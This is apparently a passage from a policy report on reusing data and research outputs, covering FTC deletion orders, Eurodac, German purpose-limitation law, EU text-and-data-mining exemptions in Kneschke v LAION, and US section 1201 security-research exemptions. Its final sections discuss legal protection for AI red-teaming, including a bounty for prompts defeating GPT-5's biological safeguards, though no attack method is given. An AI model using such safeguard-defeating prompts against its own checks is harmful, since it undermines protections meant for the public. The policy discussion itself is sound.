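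Rite Aid had used security data for security, but carelessly. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticises extending the deletion remedy from models built on unlawfully collected data to models whose use causes the harm, as in Rite Aid's case, and concludes that deletion is often inappropriate. The distinction matters for reuse because better testing and training might have made Rite Aid's system acceptable, while no change in how Everalbum used its models would have altered where the faces came from.

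The FTC has become more reluctant to impose heavy remedies since 2025. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order burdened innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The order had banned a product feature and did not concern deletion.

A closer parallel to Everalbum is the FTC's settlement with the dating site OkCupid, announced on 30 March 2026. In 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which its founders had invested. It set no restrictions on their use and did not tell the users. For 20 years, the settlement forbids OkCupid and its parent company to misrepresent their data practices. They paid nothing because, as The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) explains, the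 FTC cannot fine a company for this kind of breach of section 5. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) adds that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one requires no continuing compliance programme and no notice to users.

In April 2026, about twelve years after it received the data, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photographs. It also told a member of Congress that it had deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not say how long the models had been in use. The FTC did not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

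On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletion orders "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* described this as a sign that the agency might stop using them. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation finds a similar retreat in the FTC's 2026 order against the data broker Kochava, because the order omitted protections included in earlier ones. The FTC can still ask for deletion, but a company that trains a model on misused data now has less reason to expect it.

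### Eurodac: from asylum claims to policing

Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for each asylum claim, often the one the applicant entered first. A regulation of December 2000 set up Eurodac, a central fingerprint database, so that officials could check whether another country had already registered an applicant. Eurodac began operating in January 2003, and the regulation allowed officials to process its data only to apply the Dublin rules. The EU has since replaced the regulation twice.

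| | 2000 regulation | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2003 | July 2015 | June 2026 |
| Purposes | Assigning asylum claims | Adds police investigation of terrorism and serious crime | Adds general support for the asylum system, resettlement, temporary protection and the control of irregular migration |
| Main personal data | Fingerprints and sex | No major change | Adds face images, names, nationalities, dates of birth and identity documents |
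| Minimum age | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Storage for people who crossed a border irregularly | 2 years | 18 months | 5 years |
| People found staying illegally | Optional comparison, no storage | Optional comparison, no storage | Compulsory registration, 5 years' storage |

The European Commission argued in 2012 that police needed access because investigators with a crime-scene fingerprint that matched nobody in their own records had no efficient way to learn whether another country had registered the person as an asylum seeker. The 2013 regulation allowed access under a fairly strict procedure. Police may search only in a specific case of terrorism or serious crime, with reasonable grounds to think that the search will substantially help. They must first try national fingerprint databases, those of other member states where possible, and the EU's visa database. A separate authority checks that each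 request meets the conditions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who advises the EU institutions on privacy, objected that the existence of the data did not justify using them for another purpose. He thought the Commission had not shown why asylum seekers in particular should be open to such searches. Because claiming asylum requires giving fingerprints, the police can match a print left by an asylum seeker who has never had dealings with them, which they normally can't do for a citizen with the same record. The safeguards limit how often police search the database but do not remove this difference.

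The 2013 law also let police search the records of refugees for three years after a member state recognised them. The earlier regulation had blocked these records on recognition, and the new one removed the block, as Nexus Security's *Resistance is useless* describes. Searches could include fingerprints taken before the change, when the only permitted use was assigning asylum claims.

The next expansion took much longer. The Commission proposed it in 2016, the year after more than a million people reached Europe, and argued that governments needed to track people who moved between member states and to return those with no right to stay. Biometric Update's *EU adds face photos to Eurodac fingerprint database* reported that negotiators agreed in 2018 to add face images and lower the minimum age to six. The law passed only in May 2024, as part of a larger asylum package. The law professor Steve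 Peers (2024) notes that it extends Eurodac's purpose from supporting the Dublin system, with some police access, to supporting asylum policy in general and several other tasks. The title of the 2000 regulation named only the Dublin rules, while the title of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) mentions both identifying people staying illegally and police searches.

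Supporters justified the lower age as child protection. Fingerprints can help identify a missing child or reunite a family, and tests had suggested that matching works well enough from the age of six. The European Parliament's *Eurodac Regulation* summary lists some safeguards. An unaccompanied child should have a representative or trained adult present, and officials who can't tell whether a child has turned six should assume the child has not. The safeguard against force is less reassuring, because the 2018 agreement ruled out force against children but allowed "a proportionate degree of coercion" as a last resort.

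Police can also search a child's fingerprints, a use that child protection doesn't explain. The 2024 law also lets officials record that someone could threaten a country's internal security, but only if the person is violent or unlawfully armed, or if there are clear indications of involvement in terrorism or other serious crime.

Unlike Twitter, the EU published each change, debated it and attached conditions. That openness was an advantage because critics could object before the police gained access. But asylum seekers can't vote in the elections that decide these rules, and they can't refuse to give fingerprints without risking their claims. Because the database already existed, police access was also much easier to justify in 2012 than a plan to fingerprint every asylum seeker for the police would have been in 2000. Lawmakers elsewhere have also allowed wider uses of security data, including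 government use of shared cyber-threat data in the US.

### The German re-collection test

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has developed a test for reusing data for a new purpose, which it set out in full in April 2016 in a case about secret surveillance by the Federal Criminal Police Office. The legislature may allow a new use of intrusively collected data only if the new purpose is important enough to "justify a new collection of the data" by comparably intrusive means (German Federal Constitutional Court, 2016). The court calls this a hypothetical re-collection.

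Suppose the police lawfully tap a man's phone to prevent a bombing. In one call he discusses a plan to kidnap a banker. In another, his cousin admits to working while claiming unemployment benefit. Tapping a phone is a serious intrusion, so under the test the police may share each recording only if the constitution would allow a tap to deal with the offence it reveals. The constitution would allow one for a kidnapping, so the detectives responsible for kidnappings may have the first recording. The benefits office may not have the second, even though it already exists and would be easy to send, because minor benefit fraud would not justify a tap.

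The court does not apply the test with full strictness. The police would need evidence of a sufficiently specific danger to start a new phone tap, but they generally need only a concrete lead to a comparably serious offence or danger to reuse an existing recording. The rule is stricter for material from bugged homes and secretly searched computers, where any new use must meet the original standard of danger again.

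One judge dissented, objecting that the test went too far in allowing new uses only for equally important interests. His objection has some force, because the police who made the recording had acted lawfully and the benefit fraud is real. The majority's rule will leave some offences unpunished to keep a phone tap for terrorism from becoming a general source of evidence.

The German Federal Constitutional Court has continued to enforce these limits. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), it applied the test to a database shared by the police and intelligence services, and held that they may mine the data for new connections only to protect particularly weighty interests. Parliament had rewritten the police law in 2017 to comply with the 2016 judgment. More than seven years later, in *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024), the court found part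 of the new version unconstitutional too, including a power to keep data about accused people for possible future cases.

The test would not have helped Twitter's users, because it restricts the state, not companies. Even a version for companies would depend on how intrusive the original collection was. Asking for a phone number is a mild intrusion, so almost any lawful purpose, including advertising, would justify asking again. The test doesn't account for Twitter's users losing the chance to refuse.

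The test for a change of purpose also works best on data collected before the law changed. If German constitutional standards had governed Eurodac, a court could have asked in 2013 whether the state may fingerprint people not suspected of any crime in order to solve crimes. A search in a single murder case might still have passed, because the offence is grave and the print is a concrete lead. For people who arrived after the new law applied, police use was one of the announced purposes when officials took their fingerprints. A court would have had to review the collection itself, because there was no change of purpose to test.

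A model trained on intercepted calls would raise the same difficulty as the hospital's depression model, because the police could run it on people whose phones they never tapped. It is unclear whether the test would apply to a model that contained no personal data from the calls.

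## The copyright exception for research and the LAION image dataset

Copyright protects most photographs and texts on the web, and developers have to copy them before training a model on them. EU law allows some of this copying without a licence, under one exception for research organisations and another open to anyone. LAION, a German non-profit, has relied on both in court to defend its list of 5.85 billion captioned images, which others have used to train commercial image generators.

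### Two exemptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining means using software to analyse digital works for information such as patterns, trends or correlations. A linguist might run a program over 50,000 novels to see when a word came into fashion. Copyright doesn't protect the result, which is a fact about the novels, but the program usually has to copy the novels to find it. Before 2019, EU member states could choose whether to exempt such copying for research, and a publisher's licence could forbid mining even by a university that had paid for access. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) therefore required every member state to adopt two exemptions.

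| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Purpose condition | Text and data mining for scientific research | Text and data mining for any purpose |
| Access to the works | Must be lawful, which includes works freely available online | The same |
| Can the rights holder opt out? | No | Yes, and for works online the opt-out must be machine-readable |
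| How long copies may be kept | As long as research requires, including to verify results | As long as the mining requires |

Rights holders get no compensation for research mining. The European Parliament and Council reasoned in recital 17 that any harm to them "would be minimal" because only research bodies may use Article 3. That is plausible when the research produces published findings, but much less so when it produces a dataset or model that lets other people generate pictures that compete with the photographers' work.

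Article 3 requires researchers who keep the copies to store them securely, and recital 15 mentions preventing unauthorised use. But Article 3 does not limit what anyone does with the information the mining produces.

British law has been stricter about the copies since 2014. Its exemption has a sole-purpose test, which requires the analysis to be only for non-commercial research. Anyone who passes the copy on or uses it for something else infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. This restriction works as a re-entry clause, but again it applies only to the copy.

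### Who counts as a research organisation

Under Article 2(1) of the directive, a research organisation is a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is research, or teaching that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company with "a decisive influence" over the body may not get access to the results "on a preferential basis".

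If a car maker controls an institute and sees its findings six months before anyone else, the institute can't use Article 3. This stops the car maker from setting up its own laboratory to mine works whose owners have refused it permission. Few exemptions restrict who receives the outputs.

The restriction applies only when control and preferential access occur together. If the institute publishes all its results to everyone at the same time, the car maker has no preferential access, even if it chose the research and is the only firm able to use it. If the car maker pays for the research but doesn't control the institute, the definition doesn't prevent it from seeing the results early. Recital 12 is a little stricter, because it excludes bodies where a company's control "could result in" preferential access. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, calls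 the definition complex and expects national laws to apply it differently.

### From LAION-5B to Stable Diffusion

A press release from the German Federal Court of Justice describes how LAION made its dataset. The picture-agency association CEPIC published the release in English as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). The later steps are also well documented.

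1. In the second half of 2021, LAION took the web addresses and captions of images from an existing American dataset. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each caption matched its image, and discarded the poor matches.
2. Stability AI, a London start-up, helped to pay for the computing. Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher who co-founded LAION, told Bloomberg in 2023 that the group first received cloud processors that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000. Hugging Face also gave money.
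3. On 31 March 2022 LAION published the result, LAION-5B, free of charge. Each of its 5.85 billion entries contains a link to an image and a caption. The images themselves are not in the dataset.
4. Researchers at the University of Munich and the company Runway trained an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on parts of the dataset. Stability supplied the processors, and its chief executive put the market price of the training run at about $600,000.
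5. On 22 August 2022 Stability released the model under a licence that allows commercial use. It also sold access through its own service, DreamStudio, and in October announced that it had raised $101 million from investors.

LAION published the dataset with advice not to use it for "ready-to-go industrial products", because research into the safety of models trained on it was unfinished. But the dataset's open licence allowed commercial use.

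Stability's funding does not by itself show that it had a decisive influence over LAION. Even if it did, its access would be hard to call preferential, because LAION offered the dataset to everyone, though Stability could still benefit greatly from it.

### The charge of data laundering

The American writer and programmer Andy Baio called this kind of arrangement "data laundering" in a September 2022 essay. He argued that companies leave data collection and model training to universities and non-profits and then use the results commercially, which shields the companies from accountability and perhaps from legal liability.

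Baio's other main example was Make-A-Video, a video generator that Meta had just announced. Meta had trained it partly on a dataset of more than ten million clips that Oxford researchers had gathered from the picture agency Shutterstock. The researchers justified the collection in their paper by citing the British exemption for non-commercial research. Meta had not released a product, but Baio assumed it would eventually use the work commercially.

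Supporters of open datasets reply that LAION-5B serves everyone, because a university or a small firm can use it on the same terms as Stability, and outsiders can inspect it. Photographers have searched it for their own pictures and researchers have searched it for illegal ones, which they can't do with the private collections of large developers. This is a good argument for publishing datasets, but it doesn't address the photographers' objection that nobody asked their permission.

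The other reply is that training may be lawful in its own right, so there is nothing to launder. The structure of LAION-5B supports this to some extent. Because the dataset contains only links, whoever trains a model on it has to download the images again, and LAION's exemption does not cover that copying. A company in the EU would need Article 4 or a licence, and would have to respect any valid opt-out. According to Stable Diffusion's documentation, the model was trained on computers in the eastern United States, so EU copyright law may not have applied to that copying.

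A company that trains on LAION-5B gains little legal benefit from LAION's research status, but LAION has saved it a great deal of work by finding, checking and captioning the images.

A trained model is more useful for avoiding copyright than a list of links. A university could train a model under Article 3 on images whose owners had opted out, then publish it. A company that downloads the model copies no images, so it needs no exemption for the training. Article 3 doesn't prevent this because it sets no conditions on how the resulting model is used. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to bind models to the purpose of their training data would address the same gap, but it concerns personal data.

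### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, found that LAION had downloaded a preview of one of his photographs from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". He asked the courts to stop LAION from copying his photograph.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It relied on Germany's implementation of Article 3, and treated compiling the dataset as scientific research because researchers could later use it to gain knowledge. Quintais reports that LAION's non-commercial character was decisive, and that companies' use of the dataset did not affect that status in the court's view. Some LAION members had paid jobs at such companies, but the court did not attribute the companies' activities to LAION. Kneschke also had not shown that any company had preferential access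 to LAION's results.

The research exemption mattered a great deal at this stage because the judges suggested, without having to decide, that the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out. If so, LAION could not have relied on Article 4, and a company that had made the same dataset would probably have lost. The lawyer Fabian Reinholz told Law360 (2024) that the ruling was therefore not a general approval of AI training on copyrighted works.

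The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025, this time relying on both exemptions. According to CEPIC, it held that checking whether a caption fits an image is already text and data mining, so it did not have to decide whether training a model is. It also found that Kneschke had not shown that software in the second half of 2021 could read the agency's ban, which was written in ordinary language. Recital 18 of the directive partly supports him, because it lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of opting out. But software at the time may not have been able to read ordinary terms in any useful sense.

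The appeal court agreed that commercial developers' use of the dataset did not disqualify LAION from the research exemption. It reasoned that an open-source project makes its results available to everyone, including companies. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* describes the exemption as "broad and unrestricted". Under this reasoning, releasing an output publicly strengthens a project's claim to the exemption, however many companies then use the output.

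Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION's download was a reproduction under copyright law. He also stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, and that it did not matter whether anyone later trained AI on it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, which requires large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a report from the news agency AFP carried by Unternehmen-Heute, adds that the judges may have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

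The Federal Court had not ruled by early December 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its decision. If the court agrees that the opt-out was invalid, LAION can win under Article 4 and its status as a research organisation hardly matters. If the opt-out was valid, the court will have to decide whether LAION qualifies under Article 3 despite the commercial use of its work.

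### The EU court's first case on generative AI

The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether training a model counts as text and data mining. In a pending case, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, is suing Google over the chatbot Gemini. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general advising the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thought the questions about training were hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

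He answered them anyway, concluding that the mining exemption generally allows developers to train on protected works without permission, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). The relevant exemption is Article 4, so this applies to companies too. Developers would still need lawful access, which rules out obvious pirate sites (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*), and would have to respect opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

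EU copyright exemptions must also pass a three-step test. They may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A photographer might use the last two steps to argue that an image generator takes away her customers. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, found that the test did not call for a narrower reading of the exemption. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The opinion does not bind the court, which will rule later.

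A Munich court had taken a narrower view a year earlier, in a case that the German music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025) held that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that the German version of Article 4 covers the copying needed to assemble training data but not the copying done in training the model. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the copyright blog The IPKat, makes the related argument that no copyright exemption covers the whole of AI development.

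If the EU court follows Szpunar, companies will rarely need a research partner to train on works freely available online. They would work through a university mainly to gain access to works whose owners have opted out. Under the Munich court's view, a company that received the university's model could also be liable if the model had memorised any of those works. A photographer whose picture had influenced the model without being memorised would have a much weaker claim.

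### What happened to research-only datasets

LAION let companies use its dataset, but other researchers have tried to keep theirs within research. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined how well this worked in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three collections of images of people:

- Labeled Faces in the Wild, published in 2007, with about 13,000 photographs from news sites
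- MS-Celeb-1M, published by Microsoft in 2016, with about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people
- DukeMTMC, also from 2016, with footage of more than 2,000 people from eight cameras on the campus of Duke University

The licences of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC allowed only non-commercial use. Microsoft and Duke withdrew the datasets in 2019 after press reports about their use in surveillance research. Peng and his colleagues found that papers continued to use the data, which remained available partly because other researchers had built new datasets from it. Developers had also trained models on non-commercial data and published the models under licences that allow commercial use. The original licences often did not make clear whether their terms covered trained models.

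The study is better evidence about academics than about companies, which rarely say what data they used to train a product, so it can't show how many commercial face-recognition systems depend on these collections. Its findings are from 2021, but they fit the more recent figures from Jewitt and colleagues on how seldom restrictive licence terms survive reuse. Both concern private licences. Article 3 gives rights holders even less protection, because it doesn't require researchers to attach such terms to what they publish.

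In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset offline and, in August 2024, published a version with 2,236 suspect links removed. The withdrawal did not affect copies that other people had already downloaded, or the versions of Stable Diffusion that developers had built into their own products.

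## The US copyright exemption for security research

Since 1998, the exemptions for security research in US law on digital locks have depended partly on what researchers do with their findings. EU copyright law sets no such conditions on the results of text and data mining for research. Researchers complain that the US limits, together with strict rules about permission, deter them from looking for flaws that criminals may find anyway.

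### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of US copyright law, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly thinking of films and music, but copyright also protects software, and manufacturers lock the software in cars, pacemakers and voting machines. A researcher who bypasses such a lock to look for a flaw can break the law even without infringing the copyright. The manufacturer can claim up to $2,500 for each act, and wilful circumvention for financial gain is a crime.

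Congress wrote two exemptions for this kind of work into the statute.

| | Encryption research, subsection (g) | Security testing, subsection (j) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The researcher must have tried in good faith to get it. | The tester must have it from the owner or operator of the computer. |
| Other laws | The work must not break them. | The same |
| Use of the findings | Did she spread them in a way likely to advance knowledge of encryption, or in a way that helps people infringe copyright, invade privacy or breach security? | Did she use them solely to protect the computer's owner or operator, or share them directly with its developer? Did she keep them from helping anyone break the law? |
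| Notice | Did she tell the copyright owner, and when? | No separate factor |
| Qualifications | Is she studying, working or trained in the field? | No separate factor |

The last three rows list factors for a court to weigh, not strict conditions. Under subsection (g), publishing encryption findings counts in a researcher's favour if it is "reasonably calculated to advance the state of knowledge", as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's account of the subsection.

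Suppose a security researcher with diabetes breaks the lock on her own insulin pump and finds that a stranger could change the dose by radio. She owns the pump, so she has permission under subsection (j). If she tells the manufacturer, the first factor concerning her findings weighs in her favour. If she then describes the flaw at a conference, she alerts both other patients and potential attackers, and a court might count that against her. No court will have weighed the factors when she decides whether to give the talk.

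Subsection (j) suits a hired consultant better than an independent researcher. According to the conference report reproduced by Digital Law Online, Congress did not want to stop people from testing their own security measures or paying specialists to do it. The subsection does not cover a professor who tests a hospital's network without permission. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress relax the permission rule and abandon or clarify the factors, but Congress has not done so.

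Two early incidents show how the law could delay publication. In 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face legal action for presenting a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks. Felten withdrew the paper and presented it at another conference months later. In 2005 his student J. Alex Halderman found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs opened security holes in customers' computers. He spent several weeks consulting lawyers before publishing his findings, and customers remained exposed during that time.

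### Four rounds of rulemaking

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt further uses from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. The Librarian must consider, among other things, how the ban affects research and teaching and how circumvention affects the market for copyrighted works (U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 1201*). Each exemption lasts three years unless the Librarian renews it.

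| Round | Change to the security research exemption |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The Librarian created it for consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles and medical implants that no patient would use. Except for voting machines, research could start only after a year. |
| 2018 | It now covered every kind of device, and computers belonging to others if the owner or operator agreed. Researchers no longer needed a "controlled environment", but still had to work in one designed to avoid harm. |
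| 2021 | Researchers no longer lost the exemption by breaking another law. |
| 2024 | The Librarian renewed it without substantial change and refused a separate request for AI research. |

In 2015 Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, asked for an exemption covering computer programs, databases and devices in general. Carmakers and medical device companies objected that attackers could use published flaws to injure people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that drivers would alter their cars' emission controls. The one-year delay gave the EPA and other agencies time to prepare. Two months after writing to the Copyright Office, the EPA accused Volkswagen of hiding code in its cars to cheat emissions tests. Researchers had exposed the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road, without bypassing any software locks, but the episode weakened the argument that locking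 software limits cars' emissions.

The 2015 exemption required that circumvention be done solely for good-faith security research. It set a looser condition on the resulting information, which had to be "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or their users. "Primarily" left room for a second benefit, such as an academic publication or a reward from the manufacturer. Nobody could use or keep the information in a way that facilitated copyright infringement.

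The condition doesn't specify whose use of the information counts. If the pump researcher publishes her findings to protect patients and a criminal uses them in an attack, it is unclear whether she still meets the condition. A court would probably look at her own conduct, but the wording isn't limited to that conduct.

In 2018, Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove both uses of "solely", the condition on findings, the limits on devices and the requirement to obey every other law. Carmakers and voting-machine companies opposed a wider exemption, while the Justice Department's computer crime section supported many of the changes. The Office widened the range of devices but kept the sole-purpose test and the condition on findings, because it did not think researchers had shown that these two terms were preventing their work.

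Until 2021, the exemption required researchers to obey other laws. This made it much riskier to use, because a researcher who broke an unrelated law could also become liable under section 1201. Groups of copyright owners wanted to keep the requirement, but the Librarian of Congress replaced it with a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws.

Even after these changes, the exemption covers only the act of circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its June 2026 notice that the rulemaking cannot exempt anyone from the separate ban on trafficking in circumvention tools. The pump researcher can write a program to bypass the lock for her own tests, but giving it to a colleague to check those tests could break that ban.

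### Whether anyone abused it

The exemption has been in force for over a decade, and no publicly known attacker has used it as cover. The U.S. Copyright Office renews exemptions by a short procedure if nobody raises meaningful opposition. It has renewed this one that way every time and plans to do so again in 2027. Companies do object to exemptions they dislike. Opponents of the exemption for repairing medical devices, for example, have forced a full review of it, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

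This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the feared harm was exaggerated. Researchers don't register to use the exemption, so nobody knows how many rely on it. Someone planning an attack also has little reason to worry about copyright law.

### Controlling where the copies are

The 2024 round also dealt with outputs in an exemption for text and data mining, which lets university researchers break the digital locks on e-books and films to build a collection for computer analysis. Other universities could use the collection only to collaborate with the researchers who built it or to verify their work. Scholars asked for permission to share collections for independent projects. A laboratory at the University of Chicago reported constant requests for access to its collection of American fiction, including for projects it lacked the expertise to join.

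In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights recommended letting a university give outside academics secure access to a collection on the university's servers, but not letting it send them copies. She was inclined to accept the copyright owners' argument that later recipients would have "less motivation to protect" an asset "they were simply given". It was also unclear who would make sure that recipients kept the copies safe and did not pass them on.

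Publishers had argued that universities had not shown they could follow the existing security rules, but the Register found no evidence of a breach. Following the rules took time, however. John Bell of Dartmouth College reported that his team spent most of a one-year grant period setting up a basic system that complied with the exemption, extracting the films and organising them. At Bowdoin College, buying DVDs and breaking their locks cost only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant, and most of the rest paid people to build the collection.

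A university can check whether files have left its servers much more easily than what a distant colleague intends to do with them. A rule against files leaving the servers would be harder to apply to security research, because its most useful output is a warning that people outside the laboratory need to hear.

### The request to cover AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss, who ran a small technology company, asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The request grew to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", which includes discrimination and harmful or unreliable answers. HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, wanted legal protection for testing that goes beyond security. Its *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) explained the gap in the existing exemption for security research. Making a recruitment chatbot reveal another applicant's file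 is a security test, but checking whether it scores women's applications lower probably isn't, because the bias doesn't give anyone unauthorised access.

Supporters at the April hearing held by the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) included HackerOne, Shayne Longpre of MIT, and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers. The Justice Department's computer crime section and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises on these rules, also wrote in support of the request. In its letter, NTIA (2024) treats the request as a separate class.

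Copyright owners objected that the proposed class was too broad. The App Association, a trade group for software companies, wanted testers to get the developer's consent first. That would have brought back the main weakness of subsection (j), since a developer could refuse consent to anyone likely to embarrass it.

The Office refused the request in October 2024 because it concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. It did not refuse out of fear of abuse. Most testers send prompts to a model on a company's servers. The company can close their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms of use, and a copyright exemption would prevent neither. The Register thought the research important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better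 placed to help.

Despite the refusal, the Office stated that some common methods of testing AI do not by themselves break section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* presents this as a reason to celebrate. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, also thought the statement reduced the legal risk, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. But it covers only the methods the Office considered, and Alger notes in Security Magazine that other techniques may still be at risk. Breaking the encryption on a model stored in a phone, for instance, is much closer to what the statute forbids.

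NTIA complained after the decision that this process could not consider new problems until 2027 at the earliest. The next round is now under way, and the Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026. The Office's public summary of the proceeding names only a class on repair, so AI testing may or may not be among the other nine. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists security research but nothing on AI trustworthiness, because only existing exemptions can be renewed.

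### The Justice Department's charging policy

Researchers also have to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the act for good-faith security research.

The department's definition closely follows the copyright exemption. A researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety. The definition expressly includes online services, so it suits research on websites and hosted software better than the copyright wording, which refers to devices and machines.

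The department added that calling something security research is "not a free pass for those acting in bad faith". Its example is a person who finds flaws in devices and then demands money from the devices' owners. Prosecutors must therefore judge good faith partly by what the person did with the findings.

The policy guides federal prosecutors' discretion but gives researchers no rights in court. A later administration can withdraw it, state prosecutors can ignore it, and companies can still sue. Like the copyright exemption, it protects work on security flaws, which leaves doubt about whether it covers tests for bias.

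### Safe harbours for testing AI models

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In March 2024 Longpre and more than 20 colleagues proposed two kinds for outside testing of AI. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people for good-faith research, and under a technical one, they would not close researchers' accounts for it. The group wanted universities or other independent bodies to help decide who qualifies, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

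Account closures were a real problem. The artist Reid Southen tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films, and it did. Midjourney banned him, then banned the new accounts he opened to continue testing.

The available protections cover different risks:

| | Claim under section 1201 | Federal hacking charge | Lawsuit by the developer over hacking or its terms | Closed account |
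|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exemption | Protects | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Justice Department policy | No protection | Protects in practice | No protection | No protection |
| Legal safe harbour | Protects against the developer's own claim, if the promise includes it | Helps, because the developer has authorised the access | Protects | No protection |
| Technical safe harbour | No protection | No protection | No protection | Protects |

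After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to academic research on model safety. Companies have also offered outsiders money to attack their models, often on strict terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that defeated all its tests of GPT-5's biological safeguards. Applicants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts and findings. This strict output condition is easy to defend for a method of extracting dangerous biological information, but in a programme on bias it would let a company hide the results.

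In January 2026, HackerOne published a voluntary framework under which companies promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, reports that it covers research on safety and other unexpected behaviour, which the copyright exemption leaves out. The framework helps researchers only if the developer whose system they are testing has adopted it.

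Legislators have done less to protect security research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour in ten state bills on advanced AI for research done with a model's help. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for people who report flaws, points to a Michigan bill that would make large developers plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill doesn't regulate researchers, but a cautious developer might respond by blocking anyone who uses its model to examine a network for weaknesses, including testers hired by the network's owner.

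### Deterrence and abuse compared

Most of the evidence of deterrence comes from researchers' own accounts. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group convened by NTIA, 60 per cent of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. The Open Technology Institute's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* describes the legal uncertainty the institute faced when testing the privacy and security of consumer products. In August 2026, Specter (2026), a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told the Copyright Office in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that many researchers still receive legal threats. He cited a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas of researchers' experience of legal risk.

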